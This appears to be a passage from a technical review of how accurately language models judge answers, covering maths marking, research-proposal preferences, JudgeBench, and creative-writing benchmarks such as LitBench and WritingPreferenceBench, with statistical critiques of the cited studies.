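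The judges' instructions encouraged some of this generosity. Judges were supposed to award marks according to the points in the reference solution, but also to reward correct reasoning even if the presentation could be better. A lenient marker will overrate an answer most when much of the working is missing, because there are more gaps to fill in charitably. The models that wrote the machine answers had been told to show clear steps and all necessary calculations. The students presumably left out more. If so, a judge could be equally lenient with both groups and still make larger errors on the students' work.

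Several attempts to improve the marking helped little or made it worse. Telling Gemini to verify each step before scoring raised its rate of large errors from 28.7% to 34.8%, and a vote among several judges had a rate of 31.2%. Showing Gemini two marked student answers to the same problem lowered its rate only to 26.0%, which suggests the problem wasn't just that it didn't know how strict to be. But one example was a high-scoring answer and the other a low-scoring one, so they may not have shown Gemini much about how to mark half-right answers.

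Transcription could also explain some of the gap. The judges read handwritten exams that software had transcribed and a language model had then corrected, while the original marks came from teachers' records. If the corrections fixed a student's mistake, the judge would have seen better work than the teacher did. Mao and colleagues checked the transcriptions against the scanned pages and removed bad ones, so this probably explains a small part of the gap at most.

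The study is therefore good evidence that a judge validated on machine-written answers can do much worse on students' answers, but weak evidence that unfamiliar reasoning is the cause. Deleting steps from the machine-written answers and marking them again would help separate this explanation from missing work, which would be the more likely cause if the gap shrank.

### Expert judgement without an answer key

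Research proposals have nothing like the marking scheme that settles most disputes about a maths exam, at least until somebody does the research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, so the judges were reading a familiar kind of author, and the difficulty was in knowing what makes a proposal good.

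Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each proposal. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched other researchers' preferences only 53% of the time. After the discussions, preferences that researchers held with strong confidence matched those of people outside the discussion 68% of the time, and around 80% of the time when the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points.

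Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs that met these conditions and estimate that other researchers agree with the labels 77% of the time. The filtering makes the labels more dependable but also selects the clearest cases, so researchers would agree less often about an ordinary pair of proposals. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so a judge's score depends heavily on how well it predicts that person's taste.

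Of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5 did best with 60%, followed by Kimi K3 with 59% and Grok 4.5 with 58%. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%. Each model saw the researchers' rubric and judged every pair in both orders.

With only 92 pairs, these scores are imprecise. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n independent pairs is √(p(1 − p)/n). For Fable 5 this is √(0.6 × 0.4/92), or about 0.051. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 50% to 70%. The researchers' interval runs from about 69% to 86%, based on 85 pairs because seven were ties. Fable 5 therefore trails the researchers by 17 points, give or take 13. The true uncertainty is larger, because the 92 pairs reuse the same 50 proposals and so aren't independent.

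The highest score among 19 models also tends to overstate that model's ability. If 19 judges guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would score about 60% on average. The models' scores average 52% with a standard deviation of 5.1 points, while pure guessing would give 50% and 5.2 points. The overall scores therefore provide almost no evidence that any of these models can do the task, or that one is better at it than another. Changing the prompt could also change their ranking. Opus 5 scored 51% when asked to predict the researchers' preferences and 62% when asked for its own.

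Fable 5's answers suggest that it wasn't just guessing. In 74 of the pairs, the two proposals addressed different research questions, and Fable 5 judged 69% of these correctly, well above chance. That leaves only about four correct answers among the 18 pairs where both proposals addressed the same question.

Baig and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the difference. The rubric told researchers to judge the ideas, not how well they answered the question. The models read the same rubric, but when both proposals addressed the same question, they often preferred the one that answered it more directly. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points. That figure is rough because there were so few pairs, but it suggests some of the errors came from applying the wrong criterion, which may be easier to fix than a lack of research judgement.

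More reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest, but it didn't consistently help the other models. Giving models examples of the researchers' preferences had mixed results. Some models used the examples to look up which techniques a particular researcher liked, a shortcut that is little help in judging whether a new proposal is good.

The comparison with people is also slightly uneven. The researchers discussed the proposals with a colleague before giving their final scores, and without that discussion they barely agreed with one another. The models worked alone, so we can conclude only that they predicted these preferences less well than researchers who had conferred.

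Philosophical arguments can't be checked against an answer key either. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had models score such arguments. The models did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Models do much better at AI research when experiments can correct them. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended research problems. The model chose experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next ones. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert on each problem, measured by the computing needed to reach the same score. This result isn't directly comparable with those in TASTE, because designing experiments is a different task from judging proposals and Opus 5.5 is newer than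 the Claude models in TASTE. Still, it makes it unlikely that the models in TASTE failed merely because AI research was unfamiliar to them. They had to recognise bad ideas from the proposals alone, without the experimental results that exposed such ideas in TasteVal.

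## Why can judges assess maths and reasoning well?

A judge can work out the right answer to a maths problem and see which candidate matches it, which it can't do with a research proposal. The best models have become very good at this. In 2024, JudgeBench reported that GPT-4o did little better than guessing on its hard pairs. By spring 2026, the best judges were right on more than 90% of them. Yet those judges agree with people's preferences hardly more often than GPT-4o does. The ability to solve problems only partly explains how well models judge answers, because judges sometimes solve a problem correctly and still pick the wrong answer.

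### Solving the problem and comparing answers

*S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example. The point (4, 7) is on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find the point that must be on the graph of y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting x = 4 gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2. The point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. One candidate answers 10. The other also finds that the function's value is 2, but halves the original x-coordinate instead of doubling it, which gives (2, 2) and a sum of 4.

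A judge can get this right by solving the problem and picking the candidate whose result matches its own. It can also read the steps and notice that the halving is unjustified, without solving the whole problem.

A simple model illustrates how far solving alone could take a judge. Suppose the judge solves a problem with probability s, and always picks the matching answer when it does. When it fails, it guesses between the right answer and the wrong one. Then

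accuracy = s + (1 − s)/2

A judge that solves 20% of the problems would be right 60% of the time, and one that solves 90% would be right 95% of the time.

Real judges can do better than the formula predicts if they spot errors in problems they can't solve. They can also do worse, because a judge that makes a mistake may reach the same wrong answer as one of the candidates and confidently pick it. The formula also assumes that one answer is right and the other wrong, so it doesn't cover the half-right exam answers that judges marked poorly.

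Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that models that solved more problems generally judged more accurately. Each judge labelled one solution at a time as correct or incorrect. The researchers measured the gain from using a judge as the share of accepted answers that were correct minus the share of all answers that were correct. If a model answers half the questions correctly, and 75% of the answers the judge accepts are correct, the gain is 25 points. Gains were consistently higher on maths and logic tasks. That fits the idea that judging draws on the ability to solve the problem, since a judge can redo a calculation but can't work out a fact it never learned.

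Lu and colleagues also found that better solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers that they, or models from the same family, had written. One reason may be that many newer models check their work as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. A model that missed a mistake when checking its own answer will probably miss it again when judging that answer.

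### JudgeBench in 2024

*JudgeBench* took questions with known answers from exams, logic puzzles, maths competitions and programming contests, and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. It kept the questions that GPT-4o got right only some of the time, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. This gave 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on coding. Because the same model wrote both answers, a judge couldn't just favour the better writer.

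GPT-4o scored 50.9% when prompted for only a verdict, and 56.6% when prompted to write its own answer first. The paper compares these scores with 50% for random guessing, but a verdict counted only if it was right in both orders of the pair, so a judge that guessed independently each time would score about 25%. GPT-4o was therefore further above chance than the paper's comparison suggests, though it was still a poor judge of these pairs.

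The scoring rule also makes reward models look better by comparison, because order can't affect their choices, so guessing would still give them 50%. Five of them scored between 59% and 64%, about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the strongest general-purpose models.

Four models also tried to solve the problems themselves. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of them and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. The simple formula predicts that GPT-4o would judge 77% correctly, or 66% after allowing for the rule about order. GPT-4o probably fell short because it had written the wrong answers too, so its mistakes while judging would often have matched them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same difficulty with a second set of pairs, built from its own answers, and judged only 44.8% of them correctly.

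Maths was easier for GPT-4o to judge than to solve, and coding was the reverse. GPT-4o solved 59% of the maths problems and judged 75% of the maths pairs correctly, compared with 74% and 60% for coding. Perhaps this is because a maths solution usually ends in a value that is easy to compare with another, whereas two correct programs can look completely different, so the judge may have to trace what each one does.

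Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% at its lowest reasoning setting and 80.9% at its highest. The extra reasoning raised its score from 69% to 90% on the reasoning pairs, but only from 63% to 68% on the knowledge pairs. More reasoning helps a judge derive an answer, but helps less when the judge doesn't know a fact.

### The same benchmark in 2026

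Norman and colleagues provide the best evidence on newer judges. In March and April 2026, they ran 21 general-purpose models from nine companies as judges on three benchmarks: 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, the 350 JudgeBench pairs and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench. They measured how well the judges agreed with the reference labels, how consistent they were across repeated runs, and whether an answer's position or length biased them. They collected about 541,000 judgments over 118 runs.

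The table shows some of their results. Ranks are by kappa among the 21 judges.

| Judge | MT-Bench accuracy | MT-Bench kappa | MT-Bench rank | JudgeBench accuracy | JudgeBench kappa | JudgeBench rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 1 | 96.4% | 0.841 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 2 | 95.6% | 0.875 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 0.486 | 3 | 79.1% | 0.545 | 13 |
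| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 5 | 66.4% | 0.283 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 7 | 81.2% | 0.606 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.451 | 8 | 66.7% | 0.309 | 18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0% | 0.451 | 9 | 75.1% | 0.487 | 14 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.430 | 17 | 86.8% | 0.715 | 5 |

GPT-4o scores about ten points higher in Norman and colleagues' tests than in the original JudgeBench tests, although the pairs are the same. The prompts differ, and for the accuracy figures Norman and colleagues took one judgment per pair instead of requiring the same verdict in both orders. Progress is therefore best measured within their own results, where accuracy rises from 66.7% for GPT-4o to 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The stricter rule would lower the best judges' scores only slightly, because swapping the answers changed the verdicts of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on only about 2% of JudgeBench pairs, compared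 with 25% for Llama 3.3 and 38% for GPT-4o-mini.

Even so, the two highest accuracy figures are slightly too high, because they appear to leave out pairs on which the judge didn't name a winner. No whole number of correct verdicts out of 350 gives 96.4% or 95.6%. The kappa values are further evidence of this. When the correct answer comes first in half of the pairs and there are no ties, kappa is twice the accuracy, minus one. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy of 81.7% therefore implies a kappa of 0.634, almost exactly the reported 0.633. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy implies a kappa of 0.93, well above the reported 0.84.

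Claude Opus 4.6 has a higher kappa than Gemini despite its lower accuracy. That would make sense if Gemini named no winner in about 17 pairs and Opus in about 7. Counting those pairs as errors would give Gemini about 92% accuracy and Opus about 94%, both still far above any result from 2024.

JudgeBench contains no stories or poems, and in every pair of answers, one is objectively correct. A score of 96% on it therefore doesn't measure how well a judge can choose between two stories. Norman and colleagues mistakenly describe the benchmark as covering creative writing.

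Norman and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning or kept it very short, so the scores may understate what these judges can do. The best models still judged hard problems accurately without long written solutions, so they may have solved the problems or spotted the errors with little visible working. But JudgeBench and its source questions had been public for well over a year, so some models may also have seen the answers in training.

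### The contrast with human preferences

The 21 judges' scores vary much less on MT-Bench, where the labels are people's preferences, than on JudgeBench. They range from 78.8% to 85.1% on MT-Bench and from 64.5% to 96.4% on JudgeBench. On RewardBench, which mixes several kinds of task, they range from 82.9% to 95.6%.

Across three generations of OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 66.7% to 75.1% to 81.2%, while accuracy on MT-Bench barely changed (83.2%, 83.0% and 83.6%). Becoming better at solving problems evidently did little to help these models predict which answer people would prefer. The more likely reason is that people disagree about many MT-Bench pairs, which limits how well any judge can do. Unfamiliarity is an unlikely explanation, because both benchmarks consist of machine-written answers to questions in English and had long been public.

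A judge's rank on MT-Bench is therefore a poor guide to its rank on JudgeBench. Eleven of the 21 judges moved by at least four places between the two. Llama 3.3 70B fell the furthest, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. (The paper gives this fall as 14 places in one place and 15 in another, but its table of ranks supports 15.) MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th.

Some of this movement means little, because neighbouring judges on MT-Bench differ in kappa by less than 0.01 on average, and a different sample of questions could easily reorder them. The differences on JudgeBench are much larger. Somebody who chose Llama 3.3 over MiniMax M2.7 because of its MT-Bench rank would have gained about one point in agreement with people and lost 20 points in accuracy on problems with a right answer.

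The low kappas on MT-Bench come more from ties, which the accuracy figures leave out, than from the correction for chance. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about one third, since there are three possible verdicts (first, second or tie). With that chance rate, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy of 84.9% would give a kappa of 0.77. The reported kappa of 0.511 would mean that it agreed with people on only about 67% of all comparisons, including ties. The judges are quite good at picking the answer people prefer, but much worse at recognising when people call a tie.

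### Do judges decide by style?

A judge could also score well on maths without following the reasoning, if correct answers tend to look different from incorrect ones. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested for this. Eight models judged pairs of answers to maths problems, from primary-school arithmetic to competition questions, and said whether both, one or neither was correct. The researchers then trained simple statistical models to predict the verdicts of four of these judges, using only which words the answers contained or the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. The statistical models correctly predicted between 69% and 76% of the verdicts, and Stephan and colleagues conclude that the judges largely ignored the reasoning.

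The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Between 50% and 55% of each judge's verdicts were "both correct", so always predicting that verdict would be right about half the time. The words in an answer also reveal how hard the problem is. An answer about selling hair clips probably belongs to an easy problem that both writers got right, and one full of algebra to a harder problem. Even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from such clues. A useful comparison would be how well the same features predict the correct verdicts.

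Stephan and colleagues also found that judges favoured the stronger model's answer, even when it was wrong. When Qwen 2.5 14B was right about a competition problem and the much weaker Gemma 2 2B was wrong, the judge Llama 3.1 70B gave the correct verdict 95% of the time. On arithmetic problems where the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong, its verdict was correct only 15% of the time, though there were just 20 such cases.

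They suggest that stronger models write more convincingly. But a judge that solved every problem could show the same pattern. If a strong model fails at a problem that a weak one gets right, the problem may be one that misleads the judge too, or the answer key may be wrong. Rewriting both answers in the same style and judging them again would help distinguish these explanations.

Another of their results suggests that judges don't fully use their ability to solve problems. They compared a judge's choice between two answers with a majority vote among those answers and the judge's own solution. For the four judges they examined most closely, the vote did at least as well on average as the judge's choice.

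### When knowing the answer isn't enough

Chernyshev, Polshkov and colleagues (2024) show in *U-MATH* that a judge still makes some mistakes when it is given the correct answer, so solving the problem is not the only difficulty. They took 271 university-level maths problems that they expected to be hard to mark, and collected four machine-written solutions to each, 1,084 in total. The judge saw the problem, the correct answer and one solution, and had to say whether the solution was right.

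Their measure, the macro F1 score, averages performance on correct and incorrect solutions, and a perfect score is 100%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did best, with 90.1%. Among models without built-in reasoning, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest under the standard prompt, with 81.5%.

Checking a maths answer is difficult partly because the same answer can take many forms. It is easy to see that 0.5x, x/2 and 9x/18 are equal, but the judge may have to do a lot of algebra to compare long expressions from calculus. Some problems also have several parts, and a solution counts as correct only if it answers all of them.

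Some judges were too strict and others too lenient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 90% of the wrong solutions but accepted only 63% of the correct ones, while the small maths specialist Qwen2.5-Math 7B accepted 77% of the correct solutions but rejected only 48% of the wrong ones. Better solvers weren't always better judges. The larger Qwen2.5-Math 72B solved 69% of the benchmark's text problems and GPT-4o only 54%, but GPT-4o scored higher as a judge (77.4% against 74.0%). Being good at solving problems helps less on this test than on JudgeBench, because the judges were given the correct answer.

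Sun and colleagues had 12 models solve problems from three benchmarks and also choose between a right and a wrong answer to the same problems. Depending on the model, it misjudged 14% to 37% of the problems it solved. In the example with the point (4, 7), the small model Qwen2.5-7B found the right answer, 10, when it worked alone. As a judge, it praised the candidate that answered 4 and said the other had made a mistake.

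The table shows results for three of the models on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The "R1-distilled" model learned to reason at length from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. The last column isn't in the paper, but it follows from the other figures if they all cover the same problems.

| Model | Benchmark | Problems solved | Pairs judged correctly | Judged correctly, if solved | Judged correctly, if not solved |
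|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | 66% | 67% | 66% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | MATH | 75% | 73% | 75% | 68% |
| R1-distilled 32B | MATH | 91% | 93% | 93% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA | 32% | 51% | 56% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | GPQA | 46% | 56% | 63% | 51% |
| R1-distilled 32B | GPQA | 72% | 66% | 76% | 42% |

On MATH, two of the three models judged no better on problems they had solved than on problems they hadn't. If they simply solved each problem and compared answers, they would have done far better on the ones they had solved. Qwen2.5-7B seems to have made little use of its solving ability when judging. The R1-distilled model was accurate whether or not it had solved the problem, perhaps because it could find the faulty step, or because it solved the problem on a second attempt while judging.

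The R1-distilled model's results on GPQA fit the solving explanation better. It judged 76% of pairs correctly when it had solved the question and 42% when it hadn't. The 42% is below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that its own wrong answers sometimes led it to choose the wrong candidate.

Chance probably accounts for some of the misjudged problems. The models' outputs varied between attempts, so a model might solve a problem once by luck and then fail when judging it. But chance alone wouldn't explain why training can shrink the gap so much. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to write its own solution before judging, and based half of the reward on the solution and half on the verdict. The share of solved problems that it misjudged fell from 37% to 21%. Rewarding only the verdict reduced it to 30%, and rewarding only the solution made the model's judging worse.

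Newer reasoning models have closed much of this gap on maths without such training. Qwen2.5-32B misjudged 25% of the MATH problems it had solved, while the R1-distilled model of the same size misjudged only 7%. On GPQA, which tests hard science questions, the figures were 37% and 25%, so there was still much room for improvement.

Sun and colleagues also trained their judge on requests that have no correct answer, such as creative writing, which required a different method. They used a separate reward model to score the judge's own attempt, and rewarded the attempt if its score was closer to the preferred answer's score than to the rejected answer's. For these requests, the judge was therefore learning to match another model's estimate of what people like.

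## How accurate are judges of creative writing?

A story has no answer key, so a judge's accuracy can only mean how often it agrees with some group of readers. That depends heavily on who the readers are and what they read. In 2025, the best prompted judge matched Reddit users' preferences in 73% of story pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. On another benchmark, in which trained annotators rated machine-written texts, 14 prompted judges averaged only 54%. Their scores ranged from 42% to 69%, and about half of the texts were adverts, essays, product manuals and the like.

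### An early test with literary experts

*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) compared three models, as judges of fiction, with ten experts, including writing teachers, literary agents and professional authors. The study used 48 short stories in 12 groups, each with one story from the *New Yorker* and one each by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. Three experts assessed each story using 14 yes-or-no tests, which covered such things as pacing, the ending and originality of thought. The *New Yorker* stories passed 85% of the tests on average, GPT-4's and Claude's about 30%, and GPT-3.5's fewer than 10%.

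The same three models then applied the same tests to the same stories, listing the relevant features of a story before answering yes or no. On average, no model's answers correlated positively with the experts' answers.

The experts agreed with each other fairly well. Chance-corrected agreement on individual tests averaged 0.41, and the total number of tests a story passed correlated at 0.69 between experts. Some of that agreement must have come from the huge gap between the *New Yorker* stories and the rest. That gap should also have made the models' job easier, so they failed at a fairly easy version of the task. All three models are long out of date, and the result is now mainly of historical interest.

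### Predicting Reddit's votes

An expert judge costs $20 and takes half an hour per story, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses free labels from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, where people post stories in reply to a prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. Its test set, first released in July 2025, has 2,480 pairs of these stories, which average 550 words each. Both stories in a pair answer the same prompt, and the one with more votes counts as better.

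Votes depend on more than a story's quality, so the researchers tried to remove the effects of age and length. An older story has had longer to collect votes, so they kept only pairs in which the more popular story was also the newer one. Longer stories won 65% of the remaining pairs, so they dropped pairs until the winner was shorter about as often as it was longer. They also required at least ten votes per story and a gap of at least a quarter of the winner's votes, so a story with 14 votes could beat one with 10.

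These controls made a clear difference to the small reward models that Fein and colleagues trained. Accuracy on the test set levelled off at 65% without controlling for posting time, and at 70% when they controlled for posting time but not length. In the second case, the model mostly picked the longer story. Both training sets had at least nine times as many pairs as the final one.

Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs of stories and found that winners often had a surprising turn or a good joke, while many losers were dry or confusing. One prompt asked for a story of 50 words or fewer with a twist at the end. In the winning story, a singer fills a hall with her voice, bows to applause, then opens the microphone and pours out shampoo. In the losing story, Satan defeats God and smears his blood on the walls of an asylum.

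The table shows how often each judge agreed with the votes. The prompted judges saw every pair in both orders, and the figures are averages over the two orders.

| Judge | Agreement with Reddit votes |
|---|---|
| Best reward models trained on LitBench | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.2% |
| o4-mini | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.5% |
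| Gemma 3 12B | 65.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1% |

A standard reward model and a generative one both reached 78% after training on 43,827 pairs from the same forum. With 2,480 test pairs, sampling error is under two points either way, so their five-point lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet is unlikely to be due to chance. The standard one was built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and a Llama of that size scored only 58% when prompted, so a small model can evidently learn a lot about what this forum's users like.

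A judge trained on the forum's votes may not be learning literary quality. Fein and colleagues trained a simple linear model to predict the winner of each pair from 32 features of the text. It was right 61% of the time, slightly more often than the two weakest prompted judges. The model favoured detailed inner reflection by the main character and penalised sustained first-person narration. The researchers take these results as evidence that the votes reflect the quality of the writing. The results show that the votes depend on what is in the stories, but a forum can have consistent tastes that other readers don't share.

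The prompted judges may also have been predicting popularity. Fein and colleagues wrote six prompts and used the most accurate one for each family of models. In three prompts, they asked which story would get more votes on Reddit, and in the other three, they asked for a comparison of the writing itself.

### From Reddit to machine-written stories

Developers want to train language models with scores from reward models, so a reward model for creative writing is most useful if it also works on stories by language models. Fein and colleagues tested this by generating 64 stories for each of 40 prompts with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Their best reward model ranked the stories for each prompt, and 46 crowd workers in Britain and the United States compared the highest-ranked story with the lowest-ranked. Between 10 and 13 workers judged each pair, and they chose the highest-ranked story 56.4% of the time.

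This is weak evidence that the model generalises, although Fein and colleagues present it as confirmation. The comparison was between the best and worst of 64 stories, where a good judge should do best, and with only 40 pairs even the small lead is uncertain. The 56.4% is not directly comparable with the 78%, though, because it counts individual choices, while Reddit's votes combine the opinions of many readers. The July 2025 version of the paper gave slightly different figures, 57% and 41%, and reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these pairs.

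The paper's appendix has stronger evidence against generalisation. Fein and colleagues ran their best reward model on five other sets of writing preferences, mostly of machine-written text and edited drafts. It scored 67% on one set and 47% to 54% on the other four. Over all 4,736 pairs, it was right 52% of the time.

Unfamiliarity can explain the fall from 78% to 52%. The reward model had trained on amateur fiction and Reddit votes, but different people wrote and labeled these texts. The results don't show whether the change in writers or in labelers mattered more. The lack of an answer key can't explain the fall, because the Reddit stories have no checkable answers either.

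### A benchmark built from machine-written text

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, to test taste alone. It has 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. They released it in October 2025 and revised the paper in January 2026.

Two creative-writing instructors outlined tasks in 51 categories, from poems and fairy tales to slogans and meeting minutes. Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the outlines into full instructions, which the instructors checked. One task was to write a modern poem about a grandmother's broken refrigerator, and another was to write a professional review of an outdoor jacket. Twenty models then wrote five responses to each task.

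An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses because they had serious grammatical errors, contradicted facts or ignored the instructions. After eight hours of training, eleven annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the rest. They gave a 3 to writing that was creative and fit to publish, a 2 to competent but predictable writing, a 1 to formulaic writing, and a 0 to fundamentally flawed writing. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and there was no obvious confounding factor such as a large difference in length.

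The judges had to choose the better text for creativity, style and emotional resonance. The table shows some of the results.

| Judge | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 61.0% | 56.0% |
| o4-mini | 56.6% | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.3% | 52.0% |
| o3 | 48.1% | 42.0% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 46.4% | 50.5% |
| Average of all 14 prompted judges | 55.5% | 52.0% |
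| Average of four numerical reward models | 52.3% | 53.1% |

Ying and colleagues report an overall average accuracy of 53.9% for the prompted judges and 52.7% for the reward models that output only a number. They call both "statistically indistinguishable from random chance" and conclude that prompted judges can't reliably assess creative quality.

Many of the individual judges were not guessing. On 1,200 pairs, a judge that guessed would score between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time. Nine of the 14 judges scored above that range in English, and Doubao-1.5-Pro scored far above it. Averaging a judge that scores 69% with one that scores 46% gives a number close to chance, even though neither judge was guessing.

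Some scores were too low to be explained by guessing. On the 600 Chinese pairs, o3 scored 42%, while guessing would normally give between 46% and 54%. To be wrong that often, a judge must respond to real differences between the texts and prefer the kind of text the annotators disliked. Position bias might also have affected some scores, since the paper doesn't mention swapping the order of the two texts.

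### Problems with the numbers

The paper's most striking claim, that generative reward models reach 81.8%, is based on one model's score in English. That model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two generative reward models scored 56.8% and 62.5% in English. The three average 67% in English, slightly below Doubao-1.5-Pro. Other versions of RM-R1 judged unfamiliar material poorly in tests by Hu and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, so the 81.8% result needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it.

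Two of the four numerical reward models, AceMath-7B (which Nvidia trained to judge maths) and the much larger Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, have identical English scores in seven of eight genres and differ by one point in the eighth (48.0% and 49.0%). One row is very probably a copying error, because two unrelated models wouldn't match this closely by chance. The English average for these reward models is therefore based on at most three sets of results. The paper's claim that a 27-billion-parameter reward model does no better than an 8-billion one also depends partly on one of these two rows.

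Ying and colleagues emphasize how widely scores vary by genre, citing AceMath's fall to 18.2% on Chinese poetry. But 18.2% is 2 out of 11, and nearly all the scores in that column are multiples of one eleventh. The other percentages suggest that there are also only 11 pairs of Chinese scripts, 23 of English scripts and 25 of English poems, although the paper states that every category has at least 20 pairs in each language. A judge that guessed would get two or fewer of 11 pairs right about 3% of the time, so a few scores this low are to be expected when dozens of scores are based on so few pairs. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B's score of 85.9% on English scripts is impossible, because no whole number of pairs out of 23 gives that percentage.

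Thirteen of the 14 prompted judges scored below 50% on the 23 pairs of English scripts, and three judged only four pairs correctly. These judges evidently shared a preference that the annotators didn't, rather than choosing at random, but 23 pairs are too few to show whether they would also score this low on other scripts.

The larger genres give better evidence and show something the paper doesn't discuss. The table gives the average accuracy of the 14 prompted judges and the number of pairs implied by the percentages.

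| Genre | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 53% (321 pairs) | 66% (172 pairs) |
| Promotional and communication texts | 60% (227 pairs) | 38% (118 pairs) |

In Chinese, the judges did well on fiction and badly on promotional texts, while in English they did the reverse. The results therefore can't be explained just by stories being harder to judge than adverts. A different small team of annotators labelled each language, so differences in their standards may explain part of the reversal. The texts also differed, and the paper has no test that would separate the effect of the texts from that of the annotators.

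Functional, promotional and non-fiction texts make up about half of the benchmark. On fiction alone, with both languages combined, Doubao-1.5-Pro agreed with the annotators on 74% of pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 71%. Choosing the best two of 14 judges slightly inflates these figures, but they are about as high as the best scores on LitBench.

The pairs are also not matched for length, although the paper's abstract says they are. In English, the preferred texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792, because a minority of very long texts raises the preferred average. The preferred texts also vary about three times as much in length (a standard deviation of 1,802 words against 593). A judge that favours longer texts could gain a few points of accuracy from these differences without any sense of style.

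### Why the two benchmarks differ

Two prompted judges appear in both studies, so the choice of models doesn't fully explain the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71% on LitBench and 49% on the English half of WritingPreferenceBench, where it got only 41% of the fiction pairs right. o4-mini scored 70% and 57%, with 55% on English fiction.

The lower scores on WritingPreferenceBench may be due to more closely matched pairs. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six small judges compare school texts and student essays that teachers or other human raters had already assessed. When the researchers swapped the order of the texts, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict on readability in 66% of the most closely matched pairs and 96% of the least closely matched.

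By the annotators' scores, however, its pairs differ widely in quality. The preferred English texts average 2.9 out of 3 and the rejected ones 1.6, roughly the difference between publishable and predictable. LitBench, by comparison, allows pairs separated by as few as four votes. So similar quality within pairs can't be the main reason, unless the annotators' scores are less reliable than they look.

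Who wrote the stories may be a better explanation. People who post on Reddit range from beginners to skilled writers, and their stories differ in ways that are easy to notice. WritingPreferenceBench compares stories by recent language models, most of which write fluent, well-organised prose. LitBench offers some direct support, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with readers on 73% of the human-written pairs but did no better than chance on the machine-written ones. That comparison is imperfect because Reddit users judged the human-written pairs, while paid crowd workers judged the machine-written ones. The machine-written set also included only the pairs whose two stories got the most different scores from the reward model.

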